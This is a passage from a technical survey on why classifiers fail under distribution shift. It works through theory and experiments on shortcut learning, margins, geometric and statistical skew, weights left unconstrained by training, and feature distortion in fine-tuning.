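The theorems about sparsity favour rules that ignore most of the input. But the law of robustness implies that ignoring input directions forces a function that fits noisy labels to be steeper, and a construction by Bubeck and Sellke lets us calculate how much. To fit the labels with fewer parameters, they project the inputs onto $\tilde d = p/n$ directions, then put a bump around each projected point. Projection multiplies the distances between points by about $\sqrt{\tilde d/d}$, so the function has to be steeper by the inverse of that factor. Keeping 49 of 784 directions makes it about four times as steep.

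The resulting classifier does not depend on the other 735 directions, so no shift along them, however large, can change its prediction. Along the remaining 49 directions, its guaranteed distance is about a quarter of what it would have been. The smaller model should make fewer errors according to the capacity explanation and more according to the smoothness explanation, and either can be right, depending on the direction of the shift.

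The conflict arises only when a classifier fits noise. When the labels follow a simple rule exactly, a classifier can be smooth while using few directions, like the score $0.5a$ for the shape of the cow. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training once the loss reaches the noise level also avoids the need for extra parameters. An experiment that compares small and large models after a shift should therefore record how noisy the labels were and whether the networks fitted the noise. If they didn't, the law is no reason to expect the larger model to be smoother.

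## Theory of spurious correlations

A classifier that relies on grass may be large or small, smooth or rough, so bounds on capacity and smoothness do not determine when training produces one or when its reliance on grass causes errors. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* answers both questions exactly, but only for inputs with two coordinates.

### One core coordinate and one shortcut

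Let the label $y$ be $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel, with both equally common. The core coordinate $z$ and the shortcut coordinate $s$ also take the values $+1$ and $-1$, and they are independent given the label. The correlation of $z$ with the label is $\gamma$, and that of $s$ is $\rho$. A coordinate with correlation $c$ matches the label in a fraction $(1+c)/2$ of cases. The shift changes $\rho$ but not $\gamma$.

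The paper's example has $\gamma = 0.55$ and a training correlation of $\rho = 0.80$. The core rule, which predicts $z$, is wrong on $(1-0.55)/2 = 22.5\%$ of training cases, while the shortcut rule, which predicts $s$, is wrong on 10%. A learner that chooses between them by training error will choose the shortcut, and more data makes this choice more certain. With 600 examples, the probability of choosing the shortcut is at least 99%.

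Training can also combine the coordinates in a score $w_z z + w_s s$. Suppose it minimises the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m = y(w_z z + w_s s)$ is the margin. Without a weight penalty, the optimal weights are the log-odds that each coordinate is right, $\ln(0.775/0.225) \approx 1.24$ for the core and $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.20$ for the shortcut. The core coordinate affects the classifier's confidence, but the shortcut decides the label whenever the two disagree. The paper proves that the shortcut also decides these cases under a ridge penalty of any strength, provided that the training correlation exceeds $\gamma$.

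Whether the choice does harm depends on the test data. If the correlation falls to $-0.30$, the shortcut rule is wrong on 65% of cases, which is worse than guessing. If it falls only to 0.70, the rule is wrong on 15%, still fewer than the core rule's 22.5%. The two rules do equally well at a test correlation of 0.55. The same trained classifier could face either test set, so inspecting it alone cannot reveal which outcome to expect.

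Suppose instead that the core coordinate is perfect ($\gamma = 1$) and the training correlation is still 0.80. The loss still falls as $w_s$ increases from 0, because most examples gain margin. With a ridge penalty of $0.05(w_z^2 + w_s^2)$, the best weights are about 1.36 for the core and 0.69 for the shortcut. The score margin is then 2.05 when the coordinates agree and 0.67 when they don't. Both are positive, so the classifier makes no mistakes under any shift in $\rho$.

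When the core feature predicts the label perfectly, training only moves the classifier toward the shortcut. In the noisy example, the classifier also ends up using the shortcut as its rule, and whether that rule fails depends on how the shortcut correlates with the label in the test data.

### Why a perfect core feature may not be enough

In many image tasks, the object determines the label, yet networks still fail when the background changes. To explain this, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied only tasks that should be easy. In these tasks, the core features determine the label and keep the same distribution after the shift. The shortcut is a separate coordinate that takes two values in training and is independent of the core features given the label.

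Once logistic training has classified every training example correctly, it can lower the loss further only by increasing the score margins, and the examples with the smallest margins soon account for nearly all the remaining loss. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on a linear classifier therefore approaches the direction of the max-margin classifier, which is the classifier with the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score margin of at least 1.

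For cows and camels with one perfect core coordinate and a shortcut of $\pm B$, the max-margin classifier has to satisfy

$$w_z + B w_s \ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad w_z - B w_s \ge 1.$$

The first condition covers cows on grass and camels on sand, and the second covers the exceptions. Adding them gives $w_z \ge 1$, and the shortest solution is $w_z = 1$, $w_s = 0$. The max-margin classifier therefore doesn't use the background, however strongly it correlates with the label. This model must be missing something about real data or training. Nagarajan and colleagues found two candidates, which they call geometric and statistical skew.

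### Geometric skew

In real data, the core feature is spread over many coordinates, and some examples are harder to fit than others. Nagarajan and colleagues took handwritten digits from MNIST, passed them through 50,000 random ReLU features, and fitted max-margin classifiers that separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The more training examples they used, the longer the weight vector had to be, and the same was true for two classes of CIFAR-10. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect this happens because larger training sets contain more of the rare, difficult examples, but they don't prove that it must happen.

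This growth makes the shortcut useful. Cows on grass and camels on sand are the majority, and the exceptions are the minority. A rule based on shape alone might need weights of length 10 to give every example a score margin of 1. Because the minority is small, weights of length 1 may be enough to give it the same margin without misclassifying any majority example.

Adding a background coordinate, $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand, with a weight of 1 raises the score margin of every majority example by 1 and lowers that of every minority example by 1. Doubling the short shape weights then gives the minority a margin of $2 - 1 = 1$ and the majority at least $0 + 1 = 1$. The combined weights have length $\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2} \approx 2.2$ instead of 10, so the max-margin classifier must use the background.

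The same numbers show how much it must use it. If the background has weight $w_s$, the shape weights still have to supply a margin of at least $1 - w_s$ on every example, which takes a length of at least $10(1 - w_s)$. The total can't exceed 2.24, so $w_s$ is at least 0.78. In general, if fitting everything by shape takes length $b$ and fitting the minority takes length $a$,

$$w_s \ge 1 - \frac{\sqrt{1 + 4a^2}}{b}.$$

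Swapping the background of an example lowers its score margin by $2w_s$, which is at least 1.55 here. The classifier then mislabels an example whose margin was 1, but may still correctly label one whose margin was 3. As the minority grows, fitting it becomes nearly as hard as fitting all the training data, and an upper bound in the same theorem then forces $w_s$ towards zero.

In the clearest test of this argument, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict people's obesity levels from 20 features, such as weight and habits. In the original data, use of public transport was almost unrelated to the label, and the max-margin classifier gave it almost no weight and made no test errors. They then drew a biased training set in which public transport matched the label for 581 people and contradicted it for 10. The new classifier was right on 99.5% of test cases where the feature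 matched the label and on 57.2% where it didn't. They also confirmed that the weights needed to fit the labels using the other features grew with the number of examples, as the argument requires.

The evidence is less direct for deep networks. Nagarajan and colleagues drew lines across CIFAR-10 images and gave each of the ten classes its own colour pattern. In training, the pattern matched the class in half of the images. A ResNet, a common type of deep image network, lost at least 10 percentage points of accuracy when the correlation changed. Geometric skew predicts such a loss, but so would almost any theory in which networks learn shortcuts.

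### Errors without a correlation between colour and label

Nagarajan and colleagues also made a classifier fail when colour was unrelated to the label. They tinted 18,000 training photographs of cats and dogs, making nearly all of them bluish and about 20 greenish. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20 points on greenish test images. The drop was smaller when a tenth of the training images were greenish.

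Tint is a background feature here, but their explanation treats it as a hidden spurious feature. Each image has a blue and a green channel, whose sum is the same picture whatever the tint. The difference, blue minus green, is 0.9 times that picture for a bluish image and $-0.9$ times for a greenish one. Almost all the training images are bluish, so any pattern in the difference that separates cats from dogs in those images predicts the wrong label for the greenish ones.

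The explanation is informal, and a linear calculation shows it is incomplete. The shortest weights that fit only the bluish images give the greenish version of a picture a score with the same sign as the bluish version's and about a tenth as large. Something else, such as a constant term in the score, would have to turn those weak scores into errors. With so few greenish images, training hardly constrains how the network responds to them, so the unconstrained-direction explanation predicts a drop too.

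Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 image, regardless of class, and made it brighter at test time, as a faulty camera might. Accuracy fell by at least 27 percentage points. When they erased the picture from that channel and left only the line, brightening it no longer affected accuracy. The brighter line thus did harm only when the channel also contained a faint copy of the picture, which made the channel useful for classification.

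### Statistical skew

The max-margin classifier is where training ends up after infinite time, and real training stops much earlier. For the four kinds of example with one core and one shortcut coordinate, both $\pm 1$, Nagarajan and colleagues solved the whole course of training. They used the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, which behaves much like the logistic loss, and started from zero weights. If the shortcut matches the label in a fraction $p$ of examples, then after training time $t$

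$$\begin{aligned}
w_z + w_s &= \ln(1 + 2pt), \\
w_z - w_s &= \ln(1 + 2(1-p)t).
\end{aligned}$$

When $p = 0.9$, all examples start with the same loss, so the first update to $w_s$ is the majority's share minus the minority's, $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. At $t = 100$ the core weight is 4.12 and the shortcut weight is 1.08, a shortcut-to-core ratio of 0.26. By then the classifier gets every example right and the gradients are small. At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ the weights are 13.3 and 1.10, so training ten thousand times as long only reduces the ratio to 0.08. The shortcut weight never falls. It levels off at $\tfrac12\ln(p/(1-p))$, about 1.10, while the core weight keeps growing slowly.

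Statistical skew therefore makes the classifier rely on the shortcut in a lasting way. This reliance doesn't cause errors in this example because the core weight is larger than the shortcut weight throughout training. The classifier would fail at $t = 100$ only if the shortcut pointed the wrong way and were about four times as large as it was in training. It would fail more easily if the core signal were weaker.

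To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset with statistical but not geometric skew. They made two copies of 30,000 digits, one with a shortcut that matched the label and one with a shortcut that contradicted it. In this control set of 60,000, the shortcut was uncorrelated with the label. They then duplicated matching examples until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change which weights give every example a score margin of 1, so the max-margin classifier stays the same. Networks trained on the duplicated data were still more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut than networks trained on the control set. The result was the same with CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet.

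The two skews call for different remedies, because duplicating minority examples until the groups are the same size removes the statistical skew but leaves the geometric skew unchanged. The CIFAR-10 experiment also suggests that the two skews explain only part of the failure, since even the network trained on the control set was not fully robust to changes in the coloured lines. Nagarajan and colleagues suspected a cause specific to how neural networks learn representations, and feature contamination would be such a cause.

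### The preference for large margins

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, attribute shortcut learning to the preference for large score margins itself. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, is the logistic loss when there are two labels. In their data, the core coordinate equals the label, the shortcut coordinate is $+10$ or $-10$ and matches the label in 90% of training examples, and the other 298 coordinates are random noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut matched the label in only 10% of cases.

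The classifier can rely on the shortcut, even though it gives the wrong answer for the minority, because it can fit those few training examples by their individual noise. If the shortcut is wrong for only 10 of 2,000 examples, and each example has about 1,000 noise coordinates, the classifier needs to fit only those 10 by their noise, which takes less weight than using the core coordinate.

- Using the core coordinate alone takes a weight of 1, so the squared length of the weight vector is 1.
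- Using the shortcut takes a weight of only 0.1, because the coordinate is ten times as large. This contributes 0.01 and leaves the 10 minority examples with a score margin of $-1$.
- Raising those margins to $+1$ means adding 2 to each. An example's noise vector has a squared length of about 1,000, so adding it to the weights with a factor of $2/1000$ is enough. For 10 examples this contributes about $10 \times 4/1000 = 0.04$.

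The total is 0.05. Chance overlaps between noise vectors raise it, but it stays below 1, so the weights that use only the core coordinate can't be the shortest. Puli and colleagues prove a stronger result: if the minority is small enough, and the number of dimensions and the scale of the shortcut are large enough, the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature. Its accuracy on new minority examples, whose noise it has never seen, is then at most 50%.

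The theorem also covers cases with fewer dimensions than training examples, so shortcut learning doesn't require overparameterisation. But their experiment may fall outside the theorem's range. The theorem requires the number of dimensions to exceed a constant times the number of minority examples times $\ln(3n)$. The experiment had 300 dimensions, but with about 100 minority examples among 1,000, that product is about 800 before multiplying by the constant.

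Puli and colleagues object that Nagarajan and colleagues prove only that the shortcut gets some weight, which is attraction rather than adoption. They give an example in which the shortcut gets weight but test accuracy is still 100%. Their own theorem establishes adoption, but only for a shortcut on a much larger scale than the core feature. If the shortcut were $\pm 1$ in the example above, its weight alone would contribute 1 to the squared length, and the classifier would gain nothing by using it. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) shows that this dependence on scale is general. Max-margin classifiers favour the directions in which the data vary most, and whitening removes that advantage by transforming the data so that they vary equally in every direction.

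Another remedy is to encourage equal margins across training examples. A rule that uses only a perfect core feature can give every example the same score margin, whereas a shortcut raises some margins and lowers others. Puli and colleagues prove that, when their training data has fewer dimensions than examples, any linear classifier with equal margins on all of it uses only the core coordinate. They then designed losses that start to rise again once a margin is large enough. On Waterbirds, these losses reduced worst-group error from 29% with ordinary training to between 20% and 24%, depending on the loss. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender, they reduced it from 27% to between 17% and 21%.

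These gains support the margin argument but don't rule out other explanations. Each figure is an average of two runs, and for ordinary training on CelebA the standard deviation was 9 points. A loss that discourages large margins also discourages a network from fitting its hardest examples very closely, which might reduce errors even when no shortcuts are involved. Changing only the learning rate and weight penalty changed the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on CelebA by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues attribute this to margins as well, because the better run had similar losses in both groups.

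### Penalties, simplicity and width in regression

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* analyses regression with squared error on inputs made of $d$ core and $d$ spurious coordinates, where the target is a linear function of the core coordinates plus noise. To measure how much the model relies on the spurious coordinates, the paper replaces an input's core coordinates with those of an unrelated example and computes the covariance $C$ between the model's output and the original target. A positive $C$ can only come from the spurious coordinates.

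Without a penalty, and with enough data to determine the weights, $C$ is zero on average. Least squares recovers the true weights plus an error that comes only from noise in the targets and has no preferred direction. The unpenalised linear classifier of Puli and colleagues relied heavily on a shortcut because it was trained with a different loss. Squared error penalises a score that is too high as much as one that is too low, so it favours equal margins. On their data, least squares would give every example a margin of exactly 1 and use only the core coordinate.

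A ridge penalty changes this. If two features are strongly correlated, splitting the weight between them makes nearly the same predictions with a shorter weight vector. The paper derives a formula for $C$ that becomes exact as $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion. Suppose that all coordinates have variance 1 and that each core coordinate has correlation $\alpha$ with one spurious coordinate. The formula then reduces to

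$$C = \frac{\alpha^2 \tau}{(1+\tau)^2 - \alpha^2},$$

where $\tau$ is an effective penalty that grows with the ridge penalty. With $\alpha = 0.8$, $C$ is 0 at $\tau = 0$, 0.11 at $\tau = 0.1$ and 0.20 at its peak, $\tau = 0.6$. It then declines, to 0.05 at $\tau = 10$, because a very strong penalty shrinks all the outputs.

Ordinary validation will tend to choose a penalty on the rising part of this curve, because using the shortcut helps as long as the correlation holds. The paper proves that, given enough data and uncorrelated core coordinates of equal variance, the penalty with the lowest in-distribution test error lies where $C$ is positive and still increasing. If outputs and targets both have variance 1, a $C$ of 0.20 guarantees a squared error of at least 0.04 once the core and spurious parts are independent, which is small compared with the error of 1 from always predicting the average.

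The analysis also defines a spurious feature as simple if most of its variance lies in a few directions, as with a background whose pixels all change together. A bound on $C$ grows with the largest variance in any one direction. In photographs of boats and trucks, spreading the background's variance more evenly across directions, with the total held fixed, reduced the model's reliance on the background.

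Results on weight penalties are mixed. In the two-coordinate model, the strength of the ridge penalty doesn't affect which coordinate decides the label. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend a penalty against statistical skew because it speeds up convergence to the max-margin classifier, but that doesn't help if the max-margin classifier itself uses the shortcut. When Puli and colleagues added a very small penalty, test accuracy rose to about 50%, but larger penalties made accuracy lower than it was with no penalty. The effect of a penalty therefore depends on the loss, the scale of the features and how far training has gone, so a single experiment with weight decay can't show whether shortcuts cause the errors.

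Overparameterisation enters the regression analysis as a hidden penalty. The paper considers random-feature models, in which only the last layer is trained, with many more hidden neurons than training examples. Such a model makes almost the same predictions as linear regression with the ridge penalty

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\,p}\,\lambda,$$

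where $p$ is the number of hidden neurons, $\lambda$ is the explicit penalty, and $\mu_1^2$ and $\tilde\mu^2$ measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the activation function. Even with $\lambda = 0$ the first term remains, so the wide model relies on the shortcut where plain linear regression would not. In one experiment the hidden penalty was about 0.05 for the common tanh activation, and $C$ was clearly positive. For a nearly linear activation it was about 0.005, and $C$ was close to zero.

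The first term doesn't contain $p$, so once the model is wide enough for the theorem to apply, adding neurons doesn't increase the hidden penalty further. The theorem therefore explains why very wide models use shortcuts at all, but not why worst-group error might keep rising with model size.

### From linear models to deep networks

Most of these theorems concern models that are linear in their trained weights, and hidden layers can make a model rely more on shortcuts. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) generated data in which one feature was more predictive and the other more available, meaning easier to extract from the input. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to make a model rely too much on the more available feature.

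Puli and colleagues found that the failure they described also occurred in a network with one hidden layer of 200 units. After 40,000 passes through the data, its training loss was practically zero but its test accuracy was still below 50%. Losses that control margins raised test accuracy to 100%. In the regression paper, two-layer networks trained on coloured digits and on boats and trucks relied on the shortcut even with almost no penalty, which the random-feature theory predicts but the theory of plain linear regression does not.

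*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* gives the most direct evidence, analysing a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained. The label depends on whether two coordinates differ (the core feature), so neither coordinate is useful alone. A third coordinate, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a fraction $q$ of examples. Early in training, both features grow at similar rates, but the shortcut has a large head start because it helps immediately. Once the shortcut has produced large score margins on the majority of examples, where it matches the label, the gradients for learning the core feature become exponentially small.

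If $q$ is small enough, the network classifies almost all majority examples correctly and almost all minority examples incorrectly. This happens even with enough examples for the network to learn the core feature if there were no shortcut. In the linear model, statistical skew only slowed the core weight's progress relative to the shortcut's, and the core weight was larger throughout. Here the shortcut dominates the network's predictions for the whole training period that the theorem covers, so the linear theory correctly predicts the direction of the effect but underestimates its size.

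The theorem requires $q$ to shrink towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. When $q$ stays fixed, the minority examples eventually counteract the shortcut. In an idealised version with one neuron, the shortcut's contribution to the score stops growing at $\ln((1-q)/q)$, the log-odds from the two-coordinate example, which is about 2.2 for $q = 0.1$. The core feature then grows at a rate of about 0.40 per unit of training time for $q = 0.1$ but only 0.09 for $q = 0.01$. In simulations with a large enough minority, several neurons learned the core feature after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut.

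*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a tangent-kernel approximation, which treats a network as linear in its weights near their starting values, and reaches a similar conclusion about early training. How quickly the network first learns a shortcut depends on the strength of the feature and on dataset statistics such as the imbalance between groups. But the analysis assumes that separate sets of weights process the core feature and each shortcut, whereas in the XOR network this separation appeared only during training.

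Geometric skew is harder to extend to deep networks, because the length of a deep network's weight vector has no simple relation to its score margins. Nagarajan and colleagues instead measured how far the weights move from their initial values before the network fits its training set. They found that for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, this distance kept growing with the number of examples when the learning rate was fixed, but levelled off with a different optimiser and a decaying learning rate. They attribute the levelling to the decay, which limits how far the weights can move. Many practical networks are also trained with a decaying learning rate, so it is unclear how strong geometric skew is in them.

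## Theory of directions the training loss leaves unconstrained

Training favours a shortcut when using it lowers the loss. A classifier can also respond to input changes that never affected the training loss, because training did not remove the response. Linear models show how this happens.

### Weights that keep their initial values

Let the score be $f(x) = w \cdot x$. The gradient of the training risk is

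$$\nabla_w \hat R_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell'(f(x_i), y_i)\, x_i,$$

where $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score. Every term is a number times a training input, so the gradient lies in the span of the training inputs, the set of all their weighted sums. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of such a gradient at every step. After $T$ steps, the weights are therefore

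$$w_T = w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i x_i$$

for some numbers $c_i$. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every training input, then $w_T \cdot u = w_0 \cdot u$. However long training lasts, the weight along $u$ keeps its initial value.

Suppose the training inputs are $(1, 0)$ with target 1 and $(-1, 0)$ with target $-1$, and the loss is squared error. Training brings the first weight to 1 and leaves the second at its initial value. If that value is 0.5, the score is 1 at $(1, 0)$ but $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ at $(1, -3)$, so the predicted label flips although the first coordinate hasn't changed. A run whose second weight started at $-0.5$ has the same training loss, but it classifies $(1, -3)$ correctly and $(1, 3)$ incorrectly. If this explanation is correct, runs with different random seeds should therefore make different errors under distribution shift.

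Likewise, the red pixel's green value is 0 in every training photograph, so training never changes a linear classifier's weight on that value. Turning the pixel yellow then adds the weight's initial value to the classifier's output. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so it does train them on green elsewhere in the picture. The unconstrained directions therefore depend on the architecture as well as the data.

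Weight decay, a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ on the weights, shrinks the leftover weight toward zero. With learning rate $\eta$, each step multiplies it by $1 - \eta\lambda$. For $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, a leftover weight of 0.5 falls to 0.18 after 1,000 steps and to 0.003 after 5,000. The classifier labels $(1, -3)$ correctly after about 400 steps, when the leftover weight drops below $1/3$. The first weight stays close to 1 because the gradient of the training loss counteracts the decay.

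Some optimisers, such as Adam, also change the leftover weight without any penalty. Adam rescales the gradient separately for each weight. If every training input is a multiple of $(2, 1)$, gradient descent moves the weights only along $(2, 1)$, but Adam's first step is along $(1, 1)$ or its opposite. The data support the new value no better than the old one, since both give the same training loss.

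### A theorem for two-layer networks

Melamed and colleagues extend the argument to a network with $m$ hidden ReLU neurons,

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x).$$

The inputs have $d$ dimensions, and all training inputs lie in a linear subspace of dimension $d-\ell$. The entries of the hidden weight vectors $w_i$ start as independent Gaussians with variance $1/d$. The output weights $u_i$ are set randomly to $\pm 1/\sqrt m$ and stay fixed. Each update to $w_i$ is a linear combination of training inputs, so training never changes the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to the subspace.

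Now take any input on the subspace, and let $k$ be the number of neurons active there, meaning those with a non-negative input. With probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$, the slope of the trained network's score in the directions perpendicular to the subspace is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}.$$

Each active neuron adds its untrained weights, multiplied by $\pm 1/\sqrt m$, to this slope. After the multiplication, these weights are $\ell$ independent Gaussian numbers, each with variance $1/(md)$. The sum over $k$ active neurons has an average squared length of $k\ell/(md)$, and the 2 in the bound allows for random variation around this average.

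Melamed and colleagues ran one experiment on MNIST digits reduced to 32 directions, which leaves 752 of the 784 dimensions unused. With half the neurons active, the bound is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{752}{784}} \approx 0.49.$$

A matching upper bound is about 0.98. If every input value is around 1, an input has length about 28. At a slope of 0.49, moving about 4 units in the steepest unused direction would reduce a score of 2 to zero.

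Neurons can switch on or off during such a move, so a steep slope doesn't prove that the label flips. A second theorem shows that it does flip, and that a single direction, or its opposite, flips it for every input on the subspace. But this theorem requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\ln(m^2 d)$, which allows at most three hidden neurons when 752 of 784 dimensions are unused. Melamed and colleagues regard this condition as a limitation of their proof technique. The guaranteed distance is also large. For three neurons, one of them active with the necessary sign, the theorem guarantees a flip only within about 35 times the score, which for a score of 1 is longer than the input itself. The result becomes informative in much higher dimensions, because the length of the input grows with $\sqrt d$ and the guaranteed distance doesn't.

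Both theorems concern the worst direction, which a natural shift is unlikely to follow. Suppose a new camera moves every image along one fixed unused direction, chosen without regard to the network's initial weights. The slope along that direction is typically about $\sqrt{k/(md)}$, or 0.025 in the example, so an image would have to move roughly 80 units to cancel a score of 2. Leftover weights from random initialisation therefore explain vulnerability to deliberately chosen perturbations more easily than failures under natural shifts, unless the shift or the leftover weights are large.

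Smaller initial weights reduce the slope proportionally, and weight decay multiplies the upper bound by $(1 - \eta\lambda)^T$, as in the linear case. In the experiment with a three-layer network on reduced MNIST digits, smaller initial weights in the first layer made the network harder to fool with perturbations off the data subspace but had almost no effect on its robustness to perturbations within it.

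### Directions in which the data hardly vary

Real images don't lie exactly on a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues report that 153 directions hold 95% of the variance in MNIST and 216 hold 95% in CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values. The other directions still contain some variation, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

Directions in which the training inputs vary only slightly may stay nearly unconstrained throughout training. In a linear model with squared error, suppose that one direction has variance $s^2$ and is uncorrelated with the label and the other directions. Each gradient step then multiplies the weight along that direction by $1 - 2\eta s^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a variance of 1, the factor is 0.8, and the weight is negligible after a few dozen steps. With a variance of 0.0001, an initial weight of 0.5 is still 0.41 after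 10,000 steps.

Data on a curved surface are harder to analyse. Points on a circle span the whole plane, so no direction is perpendicular to all of them, and the linear argument no longer identifies any part of the weights that training leaves unchanged. This is true even though the points are all the same distance from the centre. Melamed and colleagues leave open the question of when a network trained on data from a curved surface is sensitive to small moves off it. Their proofs also keep the output weights fixed, although they observed similar behaviour in small networks with every layer trained.

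For deeper networks, a more general formula describes how training affects the output at a new input. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, start from a 2020 result by Domingos for gradient descent with very small steps:

$$f(x, \theta_T) = f(x, \theta_0) - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int_0^T K_t(x, x_i)\,\ell'(f(x_i, \theta_t), y_i)\,dt.$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the weights at time $t$, and the kernel $K_t(x, x_i)$ is the inner product of the gradients of the outputs at $x$ and $x_i$ with respect to the weights. In a linear model it is $x \cdot x_i$. Training changes the output at a new input $x$ only through the kernel values $K_t(x, x_i)$, so if these are zero throughout training, the output at $x$ keeps its initial value. Guo and colleagues prove versions of this result for the expected output under mini-batches, momentum and Adam,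 with an error that vanishes as the learning rate does. The proofs require smooth networks, so they cover ReLU networks only between the points where neurons switch on or off.

They also prove that, once training has converged, the remaining error lies close to the kernel's null space, the set of error patterns that gradient updates cannot reduce. But they measure this error over the training distribution, so the theorem doesn't bound the error after a shift. The formula still shows why training may leave errors on unfamiliar inputs uncorrected.

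### Feature distortion in fine-tuning

Weights left over from initialization are not always random, because many classifiers start from an encoder already trained on a large general dataset. That encoder may have learned useful sensitivities in directions along which the new training data never vary. The problem can then come from the changes that training makes.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared two ways of adapting a pretrained encoder. Linear probing freezes the encoder and trains only a new head, while fine-tuning trains both together. In their theoretical model, the encoder is a matrix $B$, the head is a vector $v$, and the prediction for an input $x$ is $v \cdot Bx$. The gradient for $B$ lies in the span of the training inputs, so fine-tuning changes the features of inputs in that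 span but not the features of inputs perpendicular to it. The head adapts only to the changed features.

A small example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$, and the pretrained encoder computes it exactly, as $b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The head multiplies the encoder's output by $v$. The training inputs are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, with targets 1 and $-1$.

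Linear probing gives $v = 1$, which is right everywhere. Fine-tuning with very small steps keeps $v^2 - b_1^2$ constant, because each of the two parameters has a gradient proportional to the other. If the head starts at $v = -2$, this constant is 3, so $v$ can never cross zero. Training ends at $v \approx -1.82$ and $b_1 \approx -0.55$, whose product is 1, so both training examples fit perfectly. But $b_2$ is still 1, so the output at $(0, 1)$ is $-1.82$ instead of 1. If the head starts at zero, the output there is 0.79, which is closer to the correct value.

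Stopping early wouldn't have helped, since $v$ was negative throughout. Kumar and colleagues similarly prove that fine-tuning in their general linear model never passes through a solution that does well outside the training span. They assume squared error, nearly ideal pretrained features, fewer training directions than input dimensions, and a shift that takes inputs outside that span. Weight decay wouldn't fix the example either, because it would shrink $b_2$, a useful coefficient here, even though the training data provides no evidence against it.

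The remedy is to train the head first and then fine-tune all the parameters. In the example, training the head gives $v = 1$, which makes the training error zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing.

Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions on ten image datasets with distribution shifts.

| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83% | 66% |
| Fine-tuning | 85% | 59% |
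| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | about 86% | about 69% |

Fine-tuning changed the features of ID images more than those of OOD images, as the theory predicts. Training the head first made both changes 10 to 100 times smaller. Fine-tuning still beat linear probing on OOD images when the pretrained features were weaker or the shift was small, as it is between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set made to resemble CIFAR-10.

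These results support feature distortion, but they don't show that it works only through unconstrained directions. Fine-tuning can also teach the encoder shortcuts in the new training data, and training the head first would limit that too, because the encoder then changes less. The larger change in ID features than in OOD features is more specific evidence, though one would expect any encoder's features to change most on data similar to its training data.

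### Training data don't determine how to extrapolate

A better optimiser cannot solve the problem by itself, because two rules may fit the same data and differ elsewhere. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, make this precise for regression. Suppose that one of two functions generated $n$ noisy observations, and that the functions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ (root mean square) over the training inputs. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then any procedure that uses only these data to decide between the functions has, for at least one of them, a probability of being right of at most

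$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Measured in units of the noise, the two sets of expected observations lie about $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon/\sigma$ apart, and the best test puts its threshold halfway between them.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and 100 observations, the bound is $\Phi(0.1) \approx 0.54$, hardly better than a coin toss. With 10,000 observations it is 0.84, and with a million it is practically 1, which is no restriction. But if the functions agree exactly on the training inputs, as the weights $(1, 0.5)$ and $(1, -0.5)$ do, the bound is one half for any amount of data. Cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out parts of the training data, has the same limit.

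In the paper's simplest experiment, a network learned the sine function on $[-\pi, \pi]$ and was then tested on $[\pi, 3\pi]$. Given the raw input $x$, it had a relative error of 0.3% on the training interval and 155.9% on the test interval. An identical network given $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs had an error of 0.3% on both intervals. A degree-9 polynomial stays within about 1.1% of the sine on the training interval but diverges from it outside, so a periodic rule and a polynomial rule both fit the training data well.

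The comparison is easy because the successful network received the answer as one of its inputs. The comparison also contained no noise, so the bound doesn't apply, as Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge. The data could in principle have distinguished the sine from the polynomial, but the network given $x$ followed neither, and its output levelled off.

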